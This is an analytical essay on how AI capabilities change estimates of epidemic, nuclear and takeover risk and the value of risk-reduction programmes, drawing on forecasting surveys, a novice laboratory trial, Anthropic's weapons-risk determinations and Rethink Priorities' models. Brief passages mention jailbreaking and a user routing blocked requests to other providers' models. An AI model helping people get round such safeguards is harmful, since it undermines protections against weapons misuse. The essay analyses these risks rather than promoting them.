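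In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. Each participant estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and then revised the estimate for thirteen hypothetical capabilities of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The median expert estimate was 0.3% initially and 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

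Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

Experts may not now put the risk at 1.5% a year. Someone who learns that AI passed a test five years early may decide that AI is more dangerous than they thought, or that the test was less informative. In a later survey of 77 forecasters and experts, after o3 had passed, the median for a very similar event was again 0.3%. The participants were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the new information had not raised estimates fivefold.

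The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their most advanced models proprietary and protected them against *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. In this scenario the safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points of risk a year, almost three times the experts' initial estimate of the total yearly risk. Work on DNA screening would then be worth far more in a world with capable AI than without it.

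Governments have taken some steps in this direction. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But the 0.4% figure depends on restrictions on access that would be hard to enforce once a capable model is free to download.

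Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from its components instead of asking for a single overall figure. He considered only attacks in which individuals or very small groups start an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would evade the authorities, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack spreads. Multiplying the result by the likely death toll gives expected deaths.

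Righetti supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps with planning. The yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, partly because he assumes that graduates without laboratory training are less likely to try than specialists are.

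His uncertainty is larger than the rise he estimates. His 90% ranges overlap widely, at 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave medians of 0.1% before and 0.6% after. The reviewers were filling in the parameters of the same model, so the agreement on a sixfold or sevenfold rise is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

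### The laboratory trial

All of these forecasts depend on whether AI helps people do laboratory work that they otherwise couldn't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked alone, with goals but no protocols. All of them had the internet, and half could also use the leading LLMs from three companies, with safety filters switched off.

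The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The LLM group's success rate was an estimated 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. These results show no sign of a benefit from the LLM, but with only nine successes in total, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate one.

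The partial results look better for the models. About 69% of the LLM group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55% of the internet group. The LLM group also did better at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 may have helped somewhat, but a fivefold effect looks very unlikely.

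The 77 people in the later survey had predicted more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast of 27% for the LLM group. The virologists' median was 40%, and superforecasters came closest, with 16%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate of that risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

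Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% in the LLM group and 5% in the internet group. In that case, the forecasters' median estimate of yearly outbreak risk was 0.7%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to raise the risk a little more than twofold, which makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive and has to avoid getting caught. They didn't expect such a gain soon, and their median forecast of the LLM group's success rate was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

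Models that match expert virologists on a test helped novices so little partly because people get less out of the models than the models can do alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives virology test scores of 22% for leading experts, 28% for novices with an LLM, and 55 to 61% for the latest models by themselves. Another reason is that the models in the trial often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND who later reviewed the transcripts concluded that frequently incorrect advice held novices back, as did their lack of hands-on skill.

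That second explanation is less reassuring about later systems. If novices failed because the models made mistakes, models that make fewer mistakes could help a lot more, whereas better models might not change much if novices failed only because nobody can learn to handle cells from a screen.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers' own assessments suggest that the models have improved since the trial. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its level for help with making known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the level for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

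In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It said the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic is judging its own product here, and outsiders have limited means of checking. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that the company depends on labour-intensive evaluations, and found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. The verdict on known weapons doesn't contradict the trial, because Hong and colleagues measured what novices achieved with models from mid-2025, while Anthropic judged what much newer models could do.

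Anthropic has also reported five cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which users sought help with work that could have supported biological weapons, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages about bird flu with Anthropic's model Claude. Safety filters had kept that person on weaker models, and the company estimated that the help had been limited. In several cases it couldn't tell whether the purpose was military or medical. Five cases at one company show that people attempt misuse, but we can't derive a yearly probability from them without knowing how many attempts went unnoticed and how many could have ended in an outbreak.

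Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that he and his colleagues expected a shock in biology like the one Mythos caused in computer security, and potentially a large bioweapon incident within a year.

### How large a change to use

The next table applies the survey and model estimates to the running example, assuming that its programme targets pandemics but is otherwise unchanged. The factor multiplies the hazard in the aligned branch. Applying it to the takeover branch too would not change the totals.

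| Source | Assumption about AI | Yearly risk before and after | Factor | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | matches the best of five virology teams | 0.3% and 1.5% | 5 | 0.00034 |
| Williams and colleagues | half of non-experts can make influenza, with safeguards | 0.3% and 0.4% | 1.3 | 0.00016 |
| Righetti | 10% more graduates can make influenza, with help in planning | 0.15% and 1.0% | 6.7 | 0.00042 |
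| Righetti's reviewers | the same | 0.1% and 0.6% | 6 | 0.00039 |
| Parry and colleagues | a repeat trial finds a fivefold gain | 0.3% and 0.7% | 2.3 | 0.00021 |

The programme's value ranges from 0.00016 to 0.00042, so AI's effect on the hazard matters about as much as a large disagreement over timelines. If AI has no effect on the hazard, delay accounts for 64% of the value. The aligned branch contributes more than delay once AI makes each year in that branch more than 1.8 times as dangerous, and all but one of these estimates are above 1.8.

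Applying these factors to the running example is a serious problem, though, because the example concerns extinction and the forecasts concern epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people (or, in the survey by Parry and colleagues, cause a trillion dollars of damage). AI that helps novices copy a known virus would make ordinary epidemics more common but might barely change the chance that a disease kills everyone, which would probably require a new pathogen. Anthropic's two levels roughly match this distinction between known and new pathogens, and its models have reached only the lower level.

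Righetti estimates that adding AI that helps discover new viruses raises expected deaths from 14,000 a year to 50,000. So the hazard of epidemics will probably rise earlier than the hazard of extinction, and the factor by which AI multiplies the extinction hazard could be close to 1 for now and much higher later. None of these studies estimates that factor.

### Nuclear war

The evidence on nuclear risk is thinner and mostly describes mechanisms without estimating their probabilities. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI can make other catastrophes more likely even if it never becomes generally intelligent. Their main example involving states is a race for AI supremacy, in which fear of falling behind could make governments less willing to cooperate, shift money from other problems to autonomous weapons, and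 raise the chance of armed conflict. A war between great powers could push them towards nuclear or biological weapons, even if the war were not itself an existential catastrophe.

They set out only to identify ways AI could raise risk, and say they didn't assess the net effect. AI could also lower the risk of war, for instance by reducing false alarms. So there is no nuclear counterpart to the 0.3% and 1.5%, and applying the example's fivefold rise to war is purely illustrative. If AI halved the nuclear hazard in the aligned branch instead, the programme would be worth about 0.000115, or 18% less than in the original example.

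Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect the same race to discourage AI safety precautions. If it does, the worlds with the most danger of war would also tend to be those with the most danger of takeover, which would make the covariance more negative. A programme against nuclear war would then have the most risk to reduce in the worlds whose futures are worth least, so multiplying averages would overstate its value even more than in the original example.

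### Dickens's argument about biology

AI may increase biological risk before reducing it. Michael Dickens argues this in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a reply to people who want to hurry towards aligned superintelligence so that it can protect humanity from engineered pandemics.

Dickens argues that nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that somebody probably will within a hundred years. If AI compresses a century of biology into a decade, that knowledge would arrive by about 2036, even if every AI model refused to help with weapons. Refusals are also unreliable, because people find ways around them and at least one competitor will probably release a less careful model. One operator in Anthropic's report used a platform that sent blocked requests on to other companies' models. Dickens treats these as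 minor difficulties. His main point is that biology can't advance in general without also producing the knowledge someone would need to build such a pathogen.

In his view, the danger ends only when AI is powerful enough to control what every scientist can do. Before then, there is a period when AI speeds up research but can't yet stop its misuse. Biological risk is smallest if this period is very short, but then people have little chance to align AI before it gains complete control. Biological risk is therefore lowest where the risk of takeover is highest. Someone who expects a slow and fairly safe transition should expect more years of heightened biological danger.

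A small example shows what this does to the covariance. Suppose the transition is equally likely to be fast or slow. The dangerous period lasts 1 year if it is fast and 10 if it is slow, the hazard during it is 0.1% a year, and a programme removes a tenth of that. The chance of a good future, worth 1, is 40% after a fast transition and 80% after a slow one. The programme is worth

0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.00042.

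Multiplying the average cut (0.00055) by the average value (0.6) gives 0.00033, which is 21% too low. If Dickens is right, ignoring the link between the two risks undervalues biosecurity.

Dickens makes a stronger case that AI raises the risk per year than that it raises the total risk. A hazard of 0.1% a year for 10 years adds up to about the same risk as 0.01% a year for 100 years, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point about speed. Dickens partly concedes this. He says that 2036 with AI might be no more dangerous than 2126 without it, but that people would have far less time to notice each new danger and prepare for it. Having less time is a real disadvantage, especially for defences that take years to build.

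One reader objected that Dickens assumes AI will speed up biology but not the means of managing it. This reader argued that in computer security, defenders who get a powerful model slightly earlier can fix the weaknesses it finds before attackers exploit them. Another replied that biology looks less favourable, because defenders must protect the whole living world, and because trust in public health and funding for it have fallen since COVID-19. This second reader also doubted the starting point, guessing that some states could already make a world-ending pathogen but have no reason to. If so, AI matters mainly because it gives this ability to small groups that might use it, as in Righetti's model.

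A third reader accepted most of the analysis but not that the only options are to speed AI up or slow it down. Developers could direct AI towards detecting outbreaks and monitoring dangerous materials, which might provide much more time without anyone having to control all of science. The experts' risk estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with safeguards, which supports this, at least for epidemics. Dickens seems right that the hazard will probably rise before it falls. How far it rises depends partly on the risk-reduction work whose value is in dispute.

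### Why past catastrophes could not settle it

A race would make takeover and nuclear war more likely in the same worlds, while on Dickens's argument, biological danger is greatest in worlds where takeover is less likely. It would be useful to measure the dependence between these risks instead of arguing about mechanisms, but even a complete record of many worlds like this one would not be enough if it showed only which catastrophe came first in each.

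Suppose nuclear war ends humanity in the 2030s in 100 of 1,000 such worlds. In the other 900, powerful AI arrives in the 2040s, and it takes over in 450 and goes well in 450. If war and takeover are independent, AI would have taken over in 50 of the 100 destroyed worlds had there been no war. The number could be 100 if the recklessness that caused the war would also have led to a takeover, or 0 if people in those worlds were careful about AI but unlucky about war.

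The record is identical in all three cases, but a programme that prevented all 100 wars would have saved 50 good futures in the first case, none in the second and 100 in the third.

Statisticians call this the problem of *competing risks*. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered an animal that can die from several causes. Each cause has a potential date, when it would kill the animal if it were the only danger, but an observer sees only the earliest date and its cause. Tsiatis proved that some set of independent potential dates would always produce exactly the same data. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit perfectly even when the risks are closely linked, so a good fit is no evidence that they are independent.

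He gave an example with two diseases, in which the chance that the first would strike after age t₁ and the second after age t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

The last term links the diseases. If the second disease disappeared, t₂ would drop out, and 37% of animals would reach the age of 10. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 14% from the same data. The analyst's model would describe the past without error but would be badly wrong about the effect of removing a disease, which is what someone trying to prevent a catastrophe needs to know.

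In the example of the 1,000 worlds, knowing how often takeover would happen if nobody ever fought a nuclear war would be enough to determine the number. In general, though, the full relationship between two risks can remain unknown even when the distribution of each one alone is fully known, as Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom (2013) point out in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models*.

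Heckman and Honoré showed in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) that measured characteristics of the individuals can make the problem solvable under certain conditions. Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, uses two such characteristics, each of which directly affects only one of the two risks. If the dependence between the risks has a certain mathematical form, comparing groups with different characteristics reveals how strong it is. The data can sometimes show that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one.

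Applying a similar method to catastrophes would require one factor that changes the risk of nuclear war but not of takeover, and another that does the reverse. The number of warheads and the supply of AI chips might serve, but rivalry between great powers probably affects both. The method would also need many histories, and we have only one, in which neither catastrophe has happened.

So we have to use judgement about mechanisms to estimate the dependence, with a separate hazard for each AI scenario. Williams and colleagues did part of this by asking how risk would change with particular AI capabilities. The formula also needs hazards that are conditional on how the AI transition ends, because the same capabilities can lead to an aligned future or to a takeover, and a programme's value depends on how dangerous the years before each outcome would be.

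## Rethink Priorities' models and the parameters that decide their results

Rethink Priorities has built several tools that compare work on reducing risks with other ways of doing good. The tools don't directly include the date of the AI transition as an input, though it can change the value of a long-lasting nuclear programme tenfold. Their results depend much more on how safe the world eventually becomes, how fast humanity spreads into space, and how much the user cares about the distant future.

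### How the cross-cause model works

Rethink Priorities announced its *cross-cause cost-effectiveness model* in November 2023. People sometimes date it to 2024, probably because Clatterbuck (2024) presented it at a conference that year, in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*. She sent her audience to the same web tool, so both dates refer to the same model.

The model estimates how much good $1,000 does, measured in *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs). One DALY is the loss of a year of healthy life. For a project that reduces existential risk, the calculation goes as follows:

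1. The user gives a range of possible values for each uncertain input, such as the project's cost or the yearly risk of extinction, or accepts the default.
2. The computer draws one value for each input, independently of the others.
3. It decides at random whether the project works, does nothing or *backfires*, meaning that it raises the risk it was supposed to lower.
4. If the project works, it cuts the yearly risk by some proportion for a few decades. It has no effect on risk after that.
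5. The computer then decides at random whether humanity suffers a catastrophe. The yearly risk of extinction is constant within each of several *risk eras* but can differ between them.
6. It counts how many years of human life the project added or destroyed, by default up to the year 3023.
7. It repeats all this 150,000 times and averages the results.

The calculation also covers catastrophes that kill many people without ending humanity. Until 3023, Earth's capacity limits the population. If the user chooses a later end date, people eventually settle other star systems, spreading at the same constant speed in every direction.

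One reader objected that 1,000 years is far too short for someone who cares about all future generations, and several times too long for someone who cares only about the next few. The team replied that its members had disagreed and settled on a compromise.

### Where AI timelines enter

The model inputs that Rethink Priorities describes don't include an arrival date for AI. Users can account for AI timelines only through the risks they assign to each era. When a reader pointed out that aligned superintelligence could lower risk for a very long time, the team suggested that anyone who expects it within 100 years could set very low risks for the time after the next century.

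That works well enough for someone who is sure that aligned AI is coming and roughly when. But someone with the weights in the running example thinks the dangerous era might last 5 years or 50, and might end in takeover. If they enter one average sequence of risks, they lose the link between how long the era lasts and how valuable the future is, which is the covariance problem again. They would do better to run the model once for each scenario and weight the results by the scenarios' probabilities.

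AI takeover is especially awkward to enter into the model. The team said that the model covers extinction and smaller catastrophes, but no outcome that leaves people alive and is as bad as extinction. Redwood Research thinks a takeover has only about a 25% chance of causing extinction. On that estimate, the model would count about three in four takeovers as survival, and would fully credit a nuclear programme for saving worlds that a misaligned AI then controls. To avoid this, the user has to enter every takeover as an extinction.

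### The default projects

The model's largest ready-made AI project is a "megaproject" that costs $8 billion to $20 billion and has a 3% chance of success. One reader calculated that, with the other inputs included, it reduces existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%. If this means 0.6 percentage points, the project removes 3 to 7.5 *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk per billion dollars. Clatterbuck reported that researchers in the field usually expect an effective project to remove 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars, so the default is not unusually pessimistic.

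A user of the first version found that the megaproject made no difference in more than 99.6% of the runs. It made a difference less often than its 3% chance of success would suggest because, in most runs where it lowers the risk, either no disaster would have happened or one still happens.

Several readers thought $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of making a difference. The team replied that money alone may not be enough to solve the technical problems of alignment, and that if the problems are easy, someone will probably solve them without the extra money. It added that even a good solution might fail for political reasons. But the team granted that $8 billion would probably have some effect, and that perhaps the defaults should include a higher chance of making a difference and a lower chance that the difference is good.

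The small AI project lowers existential risk by between 0.000001 and 0.000055 if it succeeds. For a small project on biological risk, one reader never got more than about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. That is about 50 times the model's figure of 21 DALYs for the standard that charities must meet to get funding from GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. But the reader had expected a far larger number, having set the model to assume that humanity would spread at 90% of the speed of light and might last 100 million years. The team explained that the project had prevented some smaller catastrophes in the 150,000 runs but probably no extinctions, so the average did not include the value of saving that vast future. When the team raised the probability of extinction, the result became very large.

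Another reader noticed that a project against natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as the two AI projects, and decided to trust the defaults very little. The team agreed that nobody should trust them much, but saw nothing obviously wrong with this result. Over 1,000 years, much of the value of work on natural and biological risks comes from preventing disasters that humanity would survive. The same was true of nuclear risk in the earlier comparison of catastrophe with extinction.

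The overview gives no result for a nuclear project.

The team had planned to supply authoritative defaults but could not agree on them. A reader warned that most users would rely on the defaults anyway, including the people Rethink Priorities most wants to influence. The team accepted the criticism and suggested offering several sets of defaults reflecting different views.

### Why survival time and expansion speed dominate

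Suppose people spread outwards at speed u. After t years they occupy a sphere with a volume of (4/3)π(ut)³. If each unit of volume contains d inhabitable star systems with n people each, the total number of years that people live before extinction at time T is

d × n × (π/3) × u³ × T⁴.

Doubling the number of people per star system doubles this total, but doubling the speed multiplies it by 8, and doubling the time until extinction multiplies it by 16. Nobody knows the speed or the time to within a factor of 100, and a hundredfold difference in time alone changes the total by a factor of 100 million.

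Rethink Priorities reached the same conclusion by running the model, and found that other inputs, such as the value of each life, had little effect on the result. If a user assigns almost any chance to fast expansion, however small, existential risk work gets an extremely high expected value.

Some readers thought the defaults still greatly underestimated the future. One wanted to value survival at 10^70 happy lives and feared that the model undervalued long-term work by a factor of more than 10^20. The team agreed that the model probably underestimated the future, but pointed out that users can extend the end date, raise the expansion speed and assume a quintillion minds around every star. Another reader replied that, with today's population and lifespans, 10^70 lives would require an extinction risk of only about 10^-60 per century. The first reader expected a much larger population and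 almost no risk once humanity had survived the present dangers.

Like the length of the future, this dispute matters much less for choosing between nuclear work and AI safety work than for comparing either with malaria nets.

### Why the mean changes sign

If the end date is far in the future, the average over 150,000 runs can be hugely positive one time and hugely negative the next, even with the same inputs, because so few of the runs affect the average.

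Suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. Then 150,000 runs will contain 1.5 successes on average, and about 22% of the time they will contain none. The value of each success also varies enormously, since it depends on the expansion speed and survival time drawn in that run. The run with the largest future can outweigh all the others combined, so if the project backfires in that run, the average is negative. The team suggested that if a project backfires in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of the averages might be negative.

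A negative average from one batch of runs is therefore weak evidence that a project does harm. The average stabilizes after billions of runs, and the team said soon after the launch that it would let users run that many. One reader proposed another way to avoid the problem, which is to calculate the project's effect on the probability of extinction directly and simulate only the value of the future. The team had considered similar ideas. Michael Dickens, who worked on the model as a contractor, later wrote code for calculating directly with probability distributions, but he did not rebuild the model around it.

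More runs would make the average reliable, but a single project's outcome would be just as hard to predict, because almost all of its expected value comes from very rare cases.

### What independent draws leave out

The computer draws each input separately, so a high value for one never makes a high value for another more likely. Rethink Priorities warns that correlations between inputs could reverse the results. If projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity later spreads quickly through space, their expected value could be massively negative.

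Suppose the future is worth 1,000 if humanity expands quickly, which has a 25% chance, and otherwise 1. A project helps in three-quarters of the cases where it makes a difference and backfires in the rest. If these are independent, the project's average effect in those cases is

(0.75 − 0.25) × (0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 1) = 125.

If it backfires only in the worlds with fast expansion, and in all of them, the average effect is

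0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −249.

The project still backfires in a quarter of cases and fast expansion still has a 25% chance, but the sign has changed. There is no particular reason to think real projects follow this pattern, though, and the team said that independence may be the best assumption available without evidence for a specific link.

AI does give a reason to expect one link, because aligned superintelligence would probably help people expand faster and might also lower the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that expansion is ten times faster than usual, and a 10% chance that humanity lasts ten times longer. By the formula above, the average future is about ten times as large when these always happen together as when they are independent. So the model may undervalue survival for someone who expects aligned AI to bring about both, unless they run the aligned scenario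 separately.

A reader also noticed that, when comparing two projects, the model draws new values for each one, even for facts about the world that the projects share. The nuclear project might be evaluated in a world with high extinction risk and a short future, and the AI project in a safe one. This doesn't bias either average, but it makes it harder to tell how often one project would beat the other in the same world. That matters most to people who are averse to risk, because they care about more than the average.

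### A model of the next 150 years

In a companion report on the "common-sense case" for existential risk work, Rethink Priorities (2023) left the distant future out entirely. Laura Duffy counted only the next 120 to 180 years and assumed a population and quality of life similar to today's. She then imagined twelve ways in which a $100 million project might turn out. The expected cut in risk is roughly

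chance of any effect × (chance it is good × size of the cut − chance it is bad × size of the increase).

The table shows five of the twelve scenarios, with the cuts in basis points per billion dollars.

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Cut in risk if the effect is good | Expected cut in risk | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | 13 |
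| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500 to 1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |

The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, averts about 19 DALYs per $1,000 in the same model. A project is at least ten times as cost-effective if it is expected to reduce existential risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. Duffy considered scenario 11 implausible, but the results still range from 13 to 844 across the nine scenarios she thought possible.

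The chance of backfire matters much more here than it would if successful projects removed hundreds of basis points. Scenarios 3 and 4 differ only in whether an effect is good 55% or 90% of the time, and the higher figure doubles the project's value. For someone even slightly averse to their money doing harm, every project with a 45% chance of a bad effect looked worse than doing nothing.

This model also has no separate parameter for AI timelines. Its assumption that life goes on much as it does now best fits the delay scenario. A user could account for an earlier transition by lowering the expected risk reduction. For example, if a project's benefit were spread evenly over 150 years and aligned AI removed the danger after 5, only a thirtieth of the benefit would remain. That thirtyfold reduction is about half the 65-fold difference between 13 and 844, the ends of the full range, so the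 arrival date can matter a great deal.

"Half as large" compares the 30-fold AI adjustment with the remaining range of about 65-fold. A short-lived project would need almost no adjustment.

### Muñoz Morán's year-by-year model

Arvo Muñoz Morán's 2023 model for Rethink Priorities can represent a change in risk on a particular date. Earlier models in this line used century-long periods, and he wanted shorter ones partly so that people could include AI timelines. The model has no separate input for the date when aligned AI arrives, but users can set the risk for each year and make it fall when they expect that to happen.

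If r_j is the risk of extinction in year j and v_t is the value of year t, the expected value of the world over T years is

E(w) = Σ v_t × (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) … (1 − r_t), summed from t = 1 to T.

A year counts only if humanity survives it and every year before it. A programme with persistence P reduces the risk by a fraction f for its first P years. The programme's value is the expected value of the world with the lower risks minus the expected value without them.

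Muñoz Morán combined four paths for risk with five for value, giving 20 scenarios. Risk can stay constant, fall after one time of perils, rise again in a second dangerous period, or decline gradually towards a low level. Value per year can stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or grow quickly and then level off at a maximum. He calls the dangerous periods *great filters*. AI might be the first, and a hostile alien civilisation a later one.

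For a programme that cuts risk by 0.01% of its existing level, the scenarios give values that differ by about eight orders of magnitude, even with the same persistence. Most of the difference comes from the assumed path of value over time. In the time-of-perils scenarios, the programme is worth 11 million times as much if value grows with the cube of time than if value stays constant. Clatterbuck reported that the programme is worth 110 million times as much in that cubic scenario as in one where both risk and value stay constant. These two figures imply that, if value is constant, adding a time of perils makes the programme worth only about ten times as much. A second great filter lowers the programme's value by only about a quarter.

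Clatterbuck concluded that it may be more important to influence how humanity survives than whether it does. A range of 110 million shows that some futures contain far more than others. But it doesn't show that anyone can move humanity from one path to another at a reasonable cost, so we can't tell from it which kind of work does more good.

Persistence can multiply a programme's value by up to 30, but each added year is worth less than the one before because humanity is less likely to still exist to benefit. Muñoz Morán suspects that few programmes have effects that last more than 50 years, since political and technological changes weaken them or someone else would have done the same thing later.

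### Moving the fall in risk from year 100 to year 10

His worked example shows the effect of a transition's date. It assumes an annual extinction risk of 0.223% for the first 100 years and 0.01% after that, so the chance of extinction in the first century is 20%. (The text of his report describes this as a one in five chance of surviving the century, but the calculation uses a one in five chance of extinction.) It also assumes that the universe lasts 10,000 years, that each year has a value of 1, and that a programme halves the risk for the first 5 years.

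Without the programme, the future has an expected value of about 5,117 years. The programme multiplies the chance of surviving the first 5 years by about 1.0056, and so adds roughly 0.56% to the value of everything that follows:

0.0056 × 5,117 = 28.6.

With the rounded risk of 0.22% that appears in his text, the answer would be 28.3. His figure of 28.6 needs the unrounded 0.222895%.

In this example, a year of value means 8 billion people living for a year at an average of 85% of full health, so 28.6 years is a huge amount. But no real programme would halve all extinction risk. A programme that cut the risk by 0.01% of its current level for 5 years would be worth about 0.0057 years of value, or 39 million years of healthy life.

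If the risk falls to 0.01% after 10 years instead of 100, perhaps because aligned AI arrives, the future is worth about 6,188 years and the same programme is worth 34.6 years, 21% more than before. The programme raises the chance of surviving the first 5 years by the same amount, but its value is higher because people who survive them face 90 fewer dangerous years.

An earlier transition therefore makes this programme more valuable. The result is different if the programme lasts for 50 years:

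| How long the programme halves the risk | Risk falls after 100 years | Risk falls after 10 years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 28.6 | 34.6 | up 21% |
| 50 years | 292 | 82 | down 72% |

The 50-year programme loses most of its value because there is hardly any risk left to reduce in 40 of its years. The two effects balance when a programme lasts about 12 years, so in this example a funder who comes to expect aligned AI in 10 years instead of 100 should value longer programmes less and shorter ones more.

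These results assume that the transition goes well. If a takeover in year 10 would leave nothing of value, a chance of about 17% that it happens cancels the 5-year programme's 21% gain. The comparison is slightly biased against early AI, because it includes no takeover risk for the slow world beyond the 0.223% a year.

### How low the risk eventually falls

The long-run level of risk affects the programme's value far more than the date when risk falls. Without the example's 10,000-year limit, the 5-year programme is worth 45. Lowering the long-run risk from 0.01% a year to 0.001% raises that to about 450, whereas moving the fall in risk by 90 years changed the value by only a fifth.

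A reader of Muñoz Morán's report criticised the choice of 0.01% for this reason. This seemingly low figure gives a civilisation that has survived its dangerous period only about a 1 in 10^43 chance of lasting another million years, even if it has already lasted 2 million. The reader thought this practically assumes that long-lived advanced civilisations are impossible.

The reader suggested treating the risk per century as constant but unknown, and learning about it from survival. If every level from 0% to 100% is equally likely at first, the chance of surviving n centuries is 1/(n + 1). This implies a 50% chance of extinction in the next century, which is very pessimistic, but also about a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting a million years. Civilisations that survive for a long time are mostly those whose risk was low all along, so they can reasonably expect to continue.

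Muñoz Morán accepted that the default might be too high and that risk probably won't stay constant over long periods. He welcomed models in which risk keeps falling, although he thought it might also rise. He pointed out that a risk of 0.01% a year still means a 99% chance of surviving any century.

He had also proved that in all 20 scenarios the value of reducing risk is finite, even if the universe lasts for ever. The proof assumes that risk never falls towards zero, but readers pointed out that many supporters of existential risk work expect it to. Even someone who is unsure that it will can get an infinite average value, if they give enough probability to levels of risk arbitrarily close to zero. Muñoz Morán agreed that such assumptions would restore infinite value but thought that physical limits, such as the amount of matter people can reach, might still cap it.

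Another reader disagreed with Muñoz Morán's doubts about lasting effects, and named aligned AI and self-sustaining settlements on other planets as ways to greatly reduce risk for a very long time. Muñoz Morán agreed that either would have a large effect, but thought any one intervention was unlikely to bring them much closer. His answer is reasonable for a small grant, but less convincing for AI safety work as a whole, because its main purpose is to make aligned AI more likely.

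### What Donor Compass does about AI

In 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that spreads donations across causes, together with *Donor Compass*, a quiz that recommends how to divide a donation based on the user's beliefs. This time the team included AI explicitly, as a single discount that cuts the cost-effectiveness of all non-AI work, including work on nuclear and biological risks, by 40%.

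The discount covers both the chance that an AI disaster destroys the benefits and the chance that AI makes the work unnecessary. A member of the team said it was an approximation not based on a rigorous model. He had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and combined their answers with his own judgement. He hoped to replace this informal method with formal surveys.

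A reader who expected AI to change everything doubted that a 40% discount on non-AI work was enough. The team replied that raising it to 90% would send little extra money to AI work, and would reduce the total for global catastrophic risks because the discount also applies to nuclear and biological work. Other parts of the model explain why AI work would gain so little, even though a 90% discount leaves non-AI work with only a sixth of the value it has under a 40% discount.

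Donor Compass divides the effects of each fund into six periods, from the next 5 years to more than 500 years ahead, and adds them up:

score = Σ effect in each period × weight on that period.

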